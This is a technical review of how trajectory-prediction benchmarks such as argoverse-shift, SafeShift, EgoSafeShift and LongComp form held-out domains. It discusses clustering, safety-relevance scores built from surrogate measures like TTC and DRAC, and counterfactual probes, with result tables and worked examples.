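Ye and colleagues trained five models. One is a nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar records in the training data and uses what happened next in them as its predictions. The other four are neural networks. The LSTM encoder-decoder is fairly simple and reads a trajectory one step at a time. WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT are more elaborate and were among the strongest models of their time. Ye, Zhou and Wang were among HiVT's developers. Each model makes six predictions per record.

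| Model | Seen minADE | Held-out minADE | Change in minADE | Change in minFDE | Seen miss rate | Held-out miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 m | 1.97 m | +210% | +170% | 15.2% | 55.0% |
| LSTM | 2.09 m | 2.26 m | +8% | +7% | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| WIMP | 0.75 m | 0.83 m | +11% | +12% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 m | 0.77 m | +7% | +5% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| HiVT | 0.76 m | 0.86 m | +12% | +15% | 12.6% | 15.1% |

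All five models did worse on the held-out domains by all three measures. Ye and colleagues call the degradation severe, which fits the nearest-neighbour method better than the others. LaneGCN's minADE rose by 7%, meaning that its best prediction was on average 5 cm further from the recorded path. For HiVT the difference was just under 10 cm.

Ye and colleagues consider LaneGCN the most robust of the five, and suggest that this is because it uses a lot of information about how lane centrelines lie relative to each other. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of LaneGCN without this information. Percentage changes can also make a poor model look robust. The LSTM's miss rate rose by a smaller percentage than LaneGCN's (5.3% against 7.8%), but the LSTM already missed almost two thirds of cases in the seen domains. Navarro and colleagues point out that a weak predictor may get only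 slightly worse under a shift because it already performed poorly.

### Why looking up past examples fails

The nearest-neighbour method had the lowest minADE of all five models in the seen domains, but in the held-out domains only the LSTM did worse. These results make sense because validation records come from the same seven clusters as the training records, so the method can usually find a close match. It has stored nothing from the part of the feature space that a held-out record comes from, so even its closest match is poor.

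For example, suppose the tightest bend in the stored records has a radius of 50 m, and a new car enters a 20 m bend at 10 metres per second. In three seconds the new car travels 30 m and ends up about 20 m forward and 19 m to the side. The car in the stored record, at the same speed, ended up about 28 m forward and 9 m to the side, so a method that copies its path misses the new car's endpoint by almost 13 m. A neural network that receives the lane as input can in principle output a tighter curve than any it trained on, because it computes a path from the lane's shape instead of retrieving one. The results for WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT suggest that these networks do this fairly well, though not perfectly.

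The method's coordinate system also matters. When Ye and colleagues gave it positions relative to the lane's centreline (Frenet coordinates), the rise in minADE shrank from 210% to 21%. In those coordinates, following a 20 m bend looks almost the same as following a 50 m bend, so training examples of one help with the other. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the shape of the roads, and much less to changes in how people drove along them.

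### Why the domains never overlap

Ye and colleagues checked their domains by plotting each pair in the two-dimensional PCA space. They found no overlap in any pair and concluded that the scheme had worked as they expected.

K-means assigns every point to its nearest centre, so the border between two neighbouring clusters is always a straight line halfway between their centres. Points from different clusters therefore cannot mix in the space where k-means ran, and the plot would have shown no overlap even if the records had been random numbers.

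In the ten-lane example above, the two clusters don't overlap, since one ends at 40° and the other begins at 50°, but there is no natural break between them because each lane bends 10° more than the one before. The 40° and 50° bends are in different domains although they are almost alike, and the 50° bend is grouped with the much sharper 90° one. If the second cluster became the test set, its easiest cases would hardly differ from the training data.

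The plot could have been informative if it had shown empty space between the clusters. Comparing the clusters on properties not used to form them, such as speed or traffic density (assuming that neither is among the 21 features), could also have been informative. The rise in error is better evidence that the domains of argoverse-shift differ in a way that affects models, though it doesn't show whether the held-out scenes were unfamiliar or just harder.

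### What two dimensions leave out

Ye and colleagues state that two dimensions are good enough to characterise a record and convenient for plotting. They mention supporting experiments but give no figures, and they don't report how much of the variation among records the two dimensions preserve. If the 21 features were unrelated and equally spread out, two dimensions would preserve only 2/21 of the variation, or about 10%. The features of a lane are certainly related, so the true share must be higher, but it could be 50% or 95%.

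Reducing the dimensions with PCA can bring two points closer together but never push them further apart. Records that are far apart on the plot therefore also differ in the full description, but records that are close together may differ greatly in the 19 dimensions that PCA dropped, so one domain can contain scenes that have little in common.

PCA is also sensitive to units. Suppose one feature is an angle with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians and another is a distance with a standard deviation of 20 m. Their variances are 0.25 and 400, so the distance makes up 99.9% of the total, and the most spread-out direction will be almost exactly the distance. Researchers normally avoid this by first rescaling all features to the same spread. Ye and colleagues do not mention rescaling. If they didn't rescale, a few features with large variances may have almost entirely determined the domains.

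Ye and colleagues don't specify whether the trajectory features cover only the two seconds that the model receives as input or also the three that it has to predict. If the features include the recorded future, the split could create a conditional shift as well as a covariate one, as in the earlier example of the held-out left turns.

### Which clusters to hold out, and what they mean

Ye and colleagues held out domains 7, 8 and 9 without giving a reason. K-means cluster numbers are normally arbitrary, and another run with different starting centres might number the clusters differently or produce somewhat different ones. The published results cover one of the 120 ways to choose three domains out of ten.

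The choice of which cluster to hold out could matter a great deal. Suppose k-means had sorted the ten lanes into gentle bends (0° to 30°), medium bends (40° to 60°) and sharp bends (70° to 90°). Either the medium or the sharp bends could serve as an unseen domain, but the sharp bends would probably be a much harder test, because a model would have to extrapolate beyond its training data rather than interpolate between gentler and sharper examples. A benchmark could hold out each domain in turn and report the range of results, but this would require training every model several times.

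The clusters are also hard to name. Each axis of the plot is a weighted sum of 21 features, so a domain is a region where two such sums fall within certain limits. Ye and colleagues motivate their work with straight roads and roundabouts, but they do not describe any of the ten domains in such terms. With lane-relative coordinates, minADE rose by less than 2% for all four neural networks, which suggests that the held-out domains differed from the others mainly in the shape of their lanes. But this result does not show which shapes the models got wrong, so an engineer who wanted to collect more training data would not know what to look for.

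*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) calls such bases for a split "highly entangled", meaning that a single axis combines many underlying attributes, so a rise in error can't be traced to any one of them. Its benchmark reduces the problem by clustering an agent's own situation separately from its surroundings, but each clustering still mixes many features.

### The same scheme on Waymo data

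For *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues applied the scheme of Ye and colleagues to about 170,000 Waymo scenarios, to compare it with their own split by safety relevance. They used about 135,000 scenarios for training and validation and about 35,000 for testing. They trained two models, MTR and an adapted version of the recurrent network A-VRNN, on this split and on a uniform split, a control that argoverse-shift lacks.

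Collision rate here means the average number of other agents whose recorded paths a predicted trajectory collides with. Stoler and colleagues also computed it for the recorded trajectories. The dataset contains almost no real crashes, so collisions between recorded trajectories are presumably close passes or small errors in the recorded positions.

| Split | Trajectories | Validation ADE | Test ADE | Validation collision rate | Test collision rate | Change in collision rate |
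|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Recorded | – | – | 0.008 | 0.009 | +12.5% |
| Uniform | MTR | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.062 | 0.061 | −1.6% |
| Uniform | A-VRNN | 1.80 m | 1.82 m | 0.057 | 0.058 | +1.8% |
| Clusters | Recorded | – | – | 0.009 | 0.007 | −22% |
| Clusters | MTR | 0.69 m | 0.71 m | 0.060 | 0.051 | −15% |
| Clusters | A-VRNN | 1.79 m | 1.82 m | 0.062 | 0.049 | −21% |

Displacement error rose only slightly on the held-out clusters. MTR's ADE rose from 0.69 to 0.71 m (about 3%) and its FDE from 1.50 to 1.55 m. A-VRNN's ADE rose by 3 cm, compared with 2 cm under the uniform split, so holding out clusters had hardly any additional effect. MTR's ADE was lower on the held-out clusters than on the random test set (0.71 compared with 0.73 m). A 2 cm difference between two sets of scenes is small enough to come from the choice of scenes or from chance in training.

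The percentage rise is smaller than the 7 to 12% that the stronger networks showed on argoverse-shift, but the two experiments differ too much to say why. Waymo's agents include pedestrians and cyclists, the predictions reach further into the future, and the models are different. The clusters may not be equivalent either. In their list of the scheme's features, Stoler and colleagues describe the bounds of the scenario and trajectories as "global". If this means positions in a city's coordinate system, some of the Argoverse domains could be neighbourhoods as much as types of road. The Waymo dataset does not provide such coordinates, so the same features would have measured something else there.

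The fall in collision rate is clearer. Stoler and colleagues suspect it occurred because the clustering does not take into account how dangerous a scene is. This explains why the rate did not have to rise, but not why it fell, since such clustering could just as easily have picked out more dangerous scenes than average. The fall must come from the particular clusters in the test set.

The best clue is that the collision rate of the recorded trajectories fell by 22%, about as much as the models' rates did, which suggests that road users in the held-out scenes came into conflict less often. The 22% is rough because the published rates have only three decimals. A fall from 0.009 to 0.007 could be anything from about 12% to 32% before rounding, and even the uniform split shows a change of 12.5%. But the models' rates also fell, and rounding affects them less because they are several times larger.

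These scenes may have had fewer conflicts because they contained fewer agents, wider roads, or fewer pedestrians walking close together. Collision rates adjusted for the number of nearby agents would help separate these explanations, but Stoler and colleagues don't report any. Displacement error also rose while collision rate fell on Environments, so more than one way of clustering can produce scenes that are unfamiliar to a model but no more dangerous.

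### Later ways of forming domains

Ye also led a follow-up to argoverse-shift, *A Unified Framework for Improving and Measuring the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2024), known as IMGTP. Like argoverse-shift, it clusters scenes by trajectory and map statistics. For LongComp, Stoler and colleagues extended the feature sets of IMGTP and SafeShift. The table compares how LongComp, argoverse-shift and Environments construct their clusters.

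| | argoverse-shift (2023) | LongComp (2025) | Environments (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Argoverse | Waymo | Waymo |
| Unit that is clustered | Record | Agent | Map |
| Description | 21 map and trajectory features | Past motion, lanes, traffic controls and nearby agents | Heat trace of the road graph |
| Compression | PCA, to two dimensions | Autoencoder | None reported |
| Clustering | k-means, 10 clusters | k-means, 11 clusters | Agglomerative, 10 clusters |
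| Held-out clusters | The last three by number | Those whose agents are hardest to predict | Those with the highest silhouette scores |

LongComp addresses some weaknesses of argoverse-shift. Stoler and colleagues compute its features from only the observed part of each trajectory, to keep out information about the future. They replace PCA with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. An autoencoder can preserve curved relationships between features that PCA would lose. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each have their own autoencoders, so the clusters don't merely separate cars from people on foot.

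In the harder of LongComp's two settings, Stoler and colleagues hold out the clusters with the highest average Kalman difficulty, which is the error that a simple linear motion filter makes when it forecasts an agent's motion. This is less arbitrary than holding out clusters by cluster number. But the filter's error depends on what the agent did next, so the split once again depends on the recorded future. The rule also makes the test set harder as well as less familiar.

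Stoler and colleagues checked the clusters by computing silhouette scores on data not used to form them. The scores were between 0.31 and 0.50, which they take as a sign of a reasonably well-structured space. This is a better check than a plot of non-overlapping cells, but it doesn't show that there are gaps between the clusters. The two clusters of evenly spaced lanes average 0.56 with no gap between them, although scores for one dimension and two clusters are not directly comparable with LongComp's. The autoencoders' training also includes a term that pulls the compressed points towards cluster centres, so some of the structure comes from the training rather than the traffic.

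He, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OOD Generalization of Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, use the same arrangement of seen and unseen domains as Ye and colleagues, but their domains are places rather than clusters. They use the INTERACTION dataset, which has eleven subsets, each recorded in one country and showing a roundabout, a merge or an intersection. In one experiment they train on four sets of roundabout recordings, from the United States, Germany and China, and test on a fifth, from the United States. In another they train on one subset of each road type and test on the remaining eight.

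The contents of such a test set are easier to understand than a region on a PCA plot, but a named place still combines several properties. Two roundabouts in different countries differ in size, traffic and driving habits, and the cause of an error cannot be identified from the name. The subsets also range from 0.6% to 35.2% of the data. In the roundabout experiment, the four training subsets together make up 10.9% of the dataset and the test subset 17.9%. A model could do badly on the test subset because the roundabout is unfamiliar, or because it had too few roundabouts to learn from.

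## How do researchers hold out the most safety-relevant scenes?

In *SafeShift*, Stoler and colleagues split scenes by safety relevance and used clusters of map and trajectory statistics only as a comparison. Recorded crashes are too rare to fill a test set, so they held out the scenes with the highest risk scores.

A risky scene can look calm in a recording because someone reacted early. If a driver notices a stopped car and brakes in time, the recording shows nothing alarming, even though a distracted driver would have crashed. Stoler and colleagues wanted their score to pick out these scenes too.

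### Measuring how close two road users came to a crash

Traffic researchers have the same problem with rare crashes, so they use surrogate safety measures. These are quantities, such as the time left before a collision, that researchers can calculate for any two road users, whether or not they crash. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1968, when General Motors popularised studying traffic conflicts instead of accidents alone. SafeShift uses four of these measures.

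| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | Time until two vehicles collide if neither changes speed | d / (v₁ − v₂) |
| Time headway | Time the rear vehicle needs to reach the front vehicle's current position | d / v₁ |
| Deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) | Constant braking the rear vehicle needs to avoid a collision | (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) |
| Difference in time to a conflict point (ΔmTTCP) | Smallest difference between two agents' arrival times at a point on both their paths | minₚ \|t₁(p) − t₂(p)\| |

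Here d is the gap between two vehicles in the same lane, v₁ the speed of the rear vehicle and v₂ the speed of the front one. If the rear vehicle is no faster, TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero. In the last row, t₁(p) and t₂(p) are the times at which the two agents would reach point p if they kept their current speeds.

Each measure misses some risks that another can detect. A TTC of two seconds could describe a car approaching another at 1 m/s from 2 m away, or at 30 m/s from 60 m away. DRAC distinguishes the two cases, because the slow car needs to brake at only 0.25 m/s² and the fast one at 7.5 m/s². If one car follows another at a distance of 15 m and both travel at 30 m/s, TTC is infinite, but the headway of half a second shows that the rear car is tailgating.

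ΔmTTCP is the difference between the times at which two road users on crossing paths would reach the crossing point. Suppose a car is 30 m from that point and travels at 10 m/s, while a cyclist is 21 m away and travels at 6 m/s. They would arrive after 3 and 3.5 seconds, so ΔmTTCP is 0.5 seconds. If the calculation treats them as points, they never occupy the same place at the same time, and TTC is infinite. Stoler and colleagues also calculate this difference for places such as crosswalks and stop signs. Their other pairwise features include a count of overlaps between the two trajectories and a value for how unusual the pair's combined movement is.

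Other features describe each agent on its own. They include speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), time spent waiting, the difference between the agent's speed and the speed limit, and the share of time it follows a lane. An anomaly value measures the distance between the agent's trajectory and the nearest of several typical movement patterns, which a clustering algorithm finds in the data.

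### From features to a scene score

Stoler and colleagues first convert the features so that a larger value always means more danger, for example by using 1/TTC instead of TTC. They then take the highest value each feature reaches during the scene, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. For agent i, with individual features x₁, x₂ and so on, the individual score is

I(i) = Σₖ wₖ maxₜ xₖ(i, t).

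For a pair of agents i and j, with pairwise features y₁, y₂ and so on, the social score is

S(i, j) = Σₖ uₖ maxₜ yₖ(i, j, t).

An agent's full score adds its social scores with all other agents to its individual score:

T(i) = I(i) + Σ_{j≠i} S(i, j).

The weights come from *An Automated Analysis Framework for Trajectory Datasets* by Glasmacher, Krajewski and Eckstein (2022), which describes a scoring system for comparing traffic datasets.

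The scene score is a weighted sum of the agents' scores, divided by the number of agents. An agent gets more weight the closer it comes to an agent whose future the model has to predict, so a near miss at the far edge of the scene has little effect on the score.

The division is meant to stop scenes from scoring highly just because they are crowded. It may not fully succeed, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. If every pair had a social score of 0.1, the average agent would get 0.9 from its pairs in a scene with 10 agents and 4.9 in a scene with 50. The effect should be weaker in real traffic, where most pairs are too far apart to interact.

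### The counterfactual probe

Stoler and colleagues use what they call a counterfactual probe to find scenes that were calm only because someone reacted. They replace an agent's recorded future with an imagined one and recalculate the score. The imagined agent continues along its lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver who still steers but ignores everyone else. The calculation uses Frenet coordinates, so the agent follows bends in the road. An agent without a lane, such as a pedestrian on a pavement, continues in a straight line.

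Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m behind a stopped car. In the recording it brakes at a constant 3.75 m/s² and stops after four seconds, with 10 m to spare. In the probe it doesn't brake and hits the stopped car after 40/15 ≈ 2.7 seconds.

| Time | Recorded gap | Recorded TTC | Recorded DRAC | Probed gap | Probed TTC | Probed DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² |
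| 1 s | 26.9 m | 2.4 s | 2.4 m/s² | 25 m | 1.7 s | 4.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 17.5 m | 2.3 s | 1.6 m/s² | 10 m | 0.7 s | 11.3 m/s² |
| 4 s | 10.0 m | infinite | 0 | collision at 2.7 s | – | – |

Under the weights of Glasmacher and colleagues, TTC contributes 2/TTC to the score, headway contributes 1/headway and DRAC contributes DRAC/5, each capped at 2.

| Measure | Recorded future | Probed future |
|---|---|---|
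| TTC | 0.87 | 2.00 |
| Headway | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| DRAC | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Sum | 1.86 | 6.00 |

Each agent's final score is the larger of its recorded and probed scores, here 6.00 instead of 1.86. Taking the larger score also keeps scenes where the danger came from what an agent actually did, such as a sudden swerve that assuming constant speed would remove.

The upper limits have a large effect on this result. At 2.6 seconds, the probed car is 1 m from the stopped one and would need to brake at 112.5 m/s². Without limits, DRAC would add 22.5 to the score and TTC would add 30, so a single moment would outweigh everything else in the scene. Stoler and colleagues don't mention any limits.

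When researchers probe one agent, they leave the others on their recorded paths. This matters if the danger begins with another driver. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, when the front car brakes at 5 m/s². If the probe holds only the rear car at constant speed, the cars collide after 2.8 seconds, whereas holding both at constant speed would keep them 20 m apart.

But the probe can't distinguish a hidden near miss from an ordinary stop. Glasmacher and colleagues treat braking of up to about 3.9 m/s² as normal at 15 metres per second, so the driver in the example did nothing unusual. Any car approaching a queue at a red light would also get a high probed score.

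### Results of the split

Stoler and colleagues scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes for safety relevance, held out the top 20% and split the rest at random into training and validation sets. Their held-out examples include U-turns, large intersections, and pedestrians and cyclists moving among vehicles. The remaining scenes still include some moderately risky ones, such as lane changes. The scores are continuous, so scenes just above and just below the cutoff are about equally dangerous.

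They trained the same two models as in their comparison with clusters, MTR and A-VRNN, and measured collision rate in the same way.

| Model | Measure | Seen | Held out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | Collision rate | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% |
| MTR | ADE | 0.72 m | 0.74 m | +3% |
| MTR | FDE | 1.59 m | 1.59 m | 0% |
| A-VRNN | Collision rate | 0.042 | 0.099 | +136% |
| A-VRNN | ADE | 1.99 m | 2.13 m | +7% |
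| A-VRNN | FDE | 5.26 m | 5.55 m | +6% |

Both models' collision rates more than doubled, whereas on the held-out clusters they had fallen by 15 and 21%. Selecting scenes by the score therefore yields scenes in which predicted trajectories collide with other road users more often. Overlaps between the recorded trajectories also became more common, so not every additional collision is a new mistake by the model.

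MTR's FDE stayed at 1.59 m, an endpoint error that is harmless on an empty road but can mean a collision in a crowded junction. FDE also reflects only the best candidate trajectory, while the collision rate covers the others too. MTR may have included one accurate candidate as often as before, while its other candidates had more to hit.

Part of the contrast arises because the seen set lacks the riskiest scenes and is therefore calmer than average. MTR's validation collision rate was 0.044 here and 0.062 under the uniform split. The held-out rate of 0.100 is 127% higher than the 0.044 validation rate, but 64% higher than MTR's test rate under the uniform split (0.061). The published figures are also averages over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so cyclists count as much as cars although they are much rarer.

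### How much the probe adds

Stoler and colleagues tested five versions of the score, each with its own split and its own training run of MTR.

| Futures used for the score | Seen collision rate | Held-out collision rate | Change | Change in FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 0.041 | 0.088 | +115% | 1.57 to 1.64 m |
| Constant speed for all agents | 0.046 | 0.097 | +111% | 1.61 to 1.55 m |
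| Larger of the two scores above | 0.048 | 0.098 | +104% | 1.60 to 1.59 m |
| Constant speed for one agent at a time | 0.044 | 0.099 | +125% | 1.61 to 1.58 m |
| Larger of recorded and one at a time (full score) | 0.044 | 0.100 | +127% | 1.59 to 1.59 m |

The full score produced the largest rise, and Stoler and colleagues conclude that the probe captures a fuller range of safety-relevant scenes, but the difference is modest. Recorded futures alone gave a rise of 115%, and combining them with constant speed for all agents reduced it to 104%. The 2-point difference between the last two versions is too small to interpret because rounding in the published rates could account for it.

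The held-out collision rates are somewhat stronger evidence for the probe. All four versions that use it reached between 0.097 and 0.100, compared with 0.088 for recorded futures alone. But this may partly reflect how similar the probe is to the collision measure. The probe selects scenes in which an agent that fails to brake would hit someone, and the collision rate counts predicted trajectories that hit someone. A candidate that continues at constant speed towards a stopped car will therefore score badly in the scenes the probe selects.

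Final displacement error (FDE) rose only when the score used recorded futures alone. A plausible reason is that abrupt braking and swerving raise that score and are hard to predict. The probe instead adds scenes like the approach to a queue, where the outcome may be fairly easy to predict.

The version with constant speed for all agents ignores what the agents did next, so it uses almost only information that the model receives as input. Its split should therefore be close to a pure covariate shift. The collision rate still rose by 111%, so a large rise does not require selecting scenes by their recorded outcome.

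### EgoSafeShift

The ControlledShifts suite includes a newer version of the split, called EgoSafeShift. A risky encounter between two other cars can raise a scene's SafeShift score even if it hardly affects the ego vehicle, which recorded the scene. Navarro and colleagues therefore re-score each scene to reflect how difficult the ego vehicle's own decisions are. In one held-out example, several agents cross the ego vehicle's intended path.

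The scores range from 0 to over 100, and most scenes score near the low end. Navarro and colleagues hold out the highest-scoring 15% of their roughly 45,000 Waymo scenes and train the same five models as for Environments.

| Model | Seen collision rate | Held-out collision rate | Change in collision rate | Change in minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.049 | 0.053 | +8.0% | +3.0% |
| AutoBot | 0.022 | 0.032 | +44.7% | +21.2% |
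| SceneTransformer | 0.064 | 0.078 | +20.7% | +8.1% |
| Wayformer | 0.052 | 0.066 | +26.9% | +11.5% |
| MTR | 0.055 | 0.070 | +27.5% | +10.6% |
| Mean of the changes | | | +25.6% | +10.9% |

Under the uniform split, each model's collision rate changed by between −7% and +4%. The four transformers' rises of 21 to 45% are well outside that range, but Naive's 8% rise is only just outside it. Across the three benchmarks, the mean collision rate rose only on EgoSafeShift. It fell by 5% on Environments and by 22% on the benchmark with many irrelevant road users. Navarro and colleagues regard this as support for the idea behind SafeShift, and the comparison is fairly persuasive because all three benchmarks draw on the same scenes and use the same measure.

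AutoBot's collision rate rose by the largest percentage, so it would rank worst on that measure alone, but it still had by far the lowest collision rate on the held-out scenes. Its rate rose by 0.010, compared with 0.014 or 0.015 for the other transformers.

Although minFDE rose by 11%, the mean miss rate rose by only 2%, possibly because most of the additional error occurred in cases that were already misses.

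MTR's collision rate rises by 28% in ControlledShifts, much less than the 127% in *SafeShift*, but the two experiments are hard to compare. ControlledShifts uses a smaller version of MTR and about a quarter as many scenes. The papers also define collision rate differently, so a prediction that runs through a group of pedestrians counts once in ControlledShifts but several times in *SafeShift*.

Scoring scenes from the ego vehicle's perspective also seems to change which ones score highly. Only 1% of the combined test scenes of EgoSafeShift and the benchmark with many irrelevant road users appear in both test sets. That is about 2% of either set, whereas two sets drawn independently at random would share about 15%. The highest ego scores therefore rarely occur in the most crowded scenes. This could be because the score is divided by the number of agents, and many agents in crowded scenes never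 interact with the ego vehicle.

### Comparing Waymo, Argoverse 2 and nuPlan

SafeShift's code works only with the Waymo format. *SCENARIOCHARACTERIZATION* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that converts different datasets to one format and then scores them in the same way. ControlledShifts cites the paper as a source for EgoSafeShift's scoring scheme.

The toolkit changes the original score by limiting how much each feature can contribute, giving extra weight to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and adjusting the limits and weights to the range of values in the dataset. It also probes one agent at a time and keeps the probe that increases the scene's interaction score the most, if the increase exceeds a set threshold. To save time, it probes only encounters that involve the ego vehicle.

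Navarro and colleagues applied the toolkit to 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets. The table's vehicle and pedestrian counts are averages over the middle half of the scenes, which reduces the influence of extreme cases.

| | Waymo | Argoverse 2 | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of scene | 9.1 s | 11.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Vehicles per scene | 49.2 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| Pedestrians per scene | 3.4 | 2.8 | 21.0 |
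| Scenes where the retained probe changes the ego vehicle | 34.4% | 28.3% | 19.7% |

In a further 36 to 40% of scenes in each dataset, the retained probe changed another agent. This means that in more than 70% of the Waymo scenes, a single inattentive road user would have made the situation noticeably riskier by the toolkit's standards. A successful probe is far too common to identify rare danger by itself, so a benchmark has to rely on how high the score is.

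Waymo has the most high-scoring scenes, followed by nuPlan and then Argoverse 2. Navarro and colleagues link Waymo's high scores to its dense vehicle traffic. Vehicle traffic can't explain why nuPlan ranks above Argoverse 2, because nuPlan has fewer vehicles per scene. nuPlan's many pedestrians may raise its scores, since the toolkit gives pedestrians extra weight.

They also suggest traffic density as a reason why probes of the ego vehicle succeed less often in nuPlan. Scene length could matter just as much. At 15 metres per second, a car takes 6.7 seconds to reach one stopped 100 metres ahead, so the collision would happen within Waymo's eight-second future but not within a six-second nuPlan scene.

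Navarro and colleagues also do not specify whether they used one set of weights for all three datasets. If the toolkit adjusts its weights separately for each one, a score of 10 in Waymo doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 10 in nuPlan, which would weaken the comparison.

### How well does the score track crash risk?

Glasmacher and colleagues set their weights by hand. They gave a headway of one second a value of 1 and scaled everything else relative to that, according to how critical and interesting they considered each measure. They deliberately gave unusual behaviour more weight than ordinary interactions, and they acknowledge that the values tend to be subjective. They aimed to help researchers find interesting scenes and compare datasets, so the weights did not need to match crash risk.

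*SafeShift* also uses the weights differently. Glasmacher and colleagues count acceleration only above a limit, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² in town, where the limit is 4 m/s², scores 0.1 × (5 − 4) = 0.1. Stoler and colleagues avoid such limits because they consider them too dependent on judgement. Without the limit, the same car scores 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so removing the limits changes the balance between features. The original list also has no weights for jerk, time in a lane or collisions, and *SafeShift* does not explain where its weights for these came from.

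To test their interaction score, Glasmacher and colleagues asked 24 people with a background in automated driving or automotive engineering to rate how much interaction they saw in 20 traffic situations, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score matched their ratings better than a simple count of interacting road users did, and it came closest to the average of all the ratings. But individual ratings of the same situation varied widely, with an average range of 6.7 points. The participants did not rate how likely a crash was.

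Westhofen and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling a measure valid if it comes close to the actual probability and severity of an accident. They consider TTC useful when one car follows another but much less valid at intersections, where constant-speed predictions rarely put two vehicles in the same place at the same moment. SafeShift's use of ΔmTTCP should help with this. Severity is harder to capture with these features, since TTC doesn't depend on whether the other road user is a lorry or a child. The toolkit roughly corrects for this by giving extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists.

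SafeShift's use of the maximum over time is another choice without firm support. Westhofen and colleagues list several alternatives, including the mean and the total time a measure spends below a limit, and conclude that nobody can yet say which is best. Suppose TTC drops to 1 second for a tenth of a second in one scene, and stays at 1.5 seconds for three seconds in another. The maximum of 1/TTC ranks the first scene as more dangerous. Measuring the time spent below 2 seconds would probably reverse the ranking.

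Taking the maximum also makes the score sensitive to errors. Glasmacher and colleagues attribute two of the ten highest interaction scores in inD, a dataset of German intersections, to false collisions caused by detection errors, and two to near misses. Four of the ten scenes with the highest scores for relevance, which combines interaction with anomaly, were errors. SafeShift holds out a fifth of its dataset, so errors probably make up a smaller share of its test set than of these top-ten lists.

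The measures can produce false alarms even when the tracking is correct. DRAC grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so the toolkit caps it at 20 m/s², about twice the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road. Navarro and colleagues report that up to 5% of the ego vehicle's encounters reach this cap. Even 1% of the 215,000 encounters with vehicles in their Waymo sample would be 2,150 apparently unavoidable crashes, but the dataset contains almost no crashes. Their speed-limit feature has a similar problem with pedestrians, because the difference between their speed and the limit depends almost entirely on the road.

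The individual features may also have too much influence. In the toolkit's Waymo results, individual scores are most often around 4, while interaction scores are concentrated near 0 and rarely exceed 5. If the original SafeShift score has a similar balance, some scenes could be held out because an agent drove fast or braked hard without coming close to another agent.

None of these works compares the combined score with crash records. Waymo's data alone has too few crashes for Stoler and colleagues to have tested whether high-scoring scenes lead to crashes more often. The rise in collision rates shows that the score finds scenes where predicted paths conflict with recorded ones, but whether people or self-driving cars would crash more often in those scenes remains untested.

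## Can a split isolate one source of difficulty?

Safety scores and cluster labels both combine many features, so a rise in error on a split based on either can't be traced to any one feature. The source of the error matters because a model that fails on fast roads needs different training data from one that fails in crowds.

For LongComp, Stoler and colleagues tried to separate the causes by giving each agent two labels instead of one. The idea comes from compositional zero-shot learning, an image recognition task in which every label is a pair, such as an object and an attribute. For example, a model might train on pictures of wet dogs and dry cats and then have to recognise a wet cat. LongComp uses pairs of driving contexts, and the model has to predict an agent's motion instead of naming the pair.

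### An ego context and a social context

The ego context describes the agent whose future the model predicts. This agent can be any vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, not just the ego vehicle. The context covers the agent's speed, acceleration and curvature, its lane and the speed limit, and its distance from stop signs, crosswalks, traffic lights and speed bumps.

The social context describes the other agents. It includes how crowded the scene is and details of the nearest moving agent in each of nine positions, such as ahead in the same lane or crossing from the left. These details include the closing speed and the difference between the two agents' arrival times at a possible conflict point.

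Crash researchers also consider the driver's experience and state of mind, the vehicle's condition and the weather. Stoler and colleagues left these out because large motion datasets contain little information about them.

They calculated both descriptions from the 1.1 seconds of motion that the model observes, using about 500,000 agent trajectories from the Waymo dataset. To get lists of equal length, they summarised each changing quantity by its mean, spread, extremes and average slope. Where something was missing, such as a stop sign, they filled the gap with zeros and added a marker for the absence. This gave 346 numbers for the ego context and 1,443 for the social context. Separate autoencoders compressed each list to 16 numbers, and k-means then sorted each kind of context into 11 clusters, giving 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs for each type of agent.

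### Using Kalman difficulty to choose what to hold out

LongComp holds out the contexts with the highest Kalman difficulty. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024), a framework for comparing prediction models across datasets, defines this as the final displacement error of a linear Kalman filter. The filter estimates an agent's current motion from its noisy past positions and extends that motion into the future. It uses no map or information about other agents, so its error is large when the agent does not simply continue its past motion.

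Suppose three cars have all been driving straight at 10 m/s, and the filter predicts that each will continue at that speed. One does, one brakes at 2.5 m/s² until it stops, and one makes a 90° left turn with a radius of 20 m.

| What the car does | Error at 2 s | Error at 4 s | Error at 6 s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues straight | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Brakes to a stop | 5 m | 20 m | 40 m | 21.7 m |
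| Turns left | 9.7 m | 34.9 m | 62.9 m | 35.8 m |

Feng and colleagues classify cases by the error at the end of the prediction, calling those below 30 m easy, 30 to 50 m medium, and 50 to 100 m hard. At six seconds, the three cars would be easy, medium and hard, respectively. Stoler and colleagues average the errors at two, four and six seconds, then average the result over all agents in a context.

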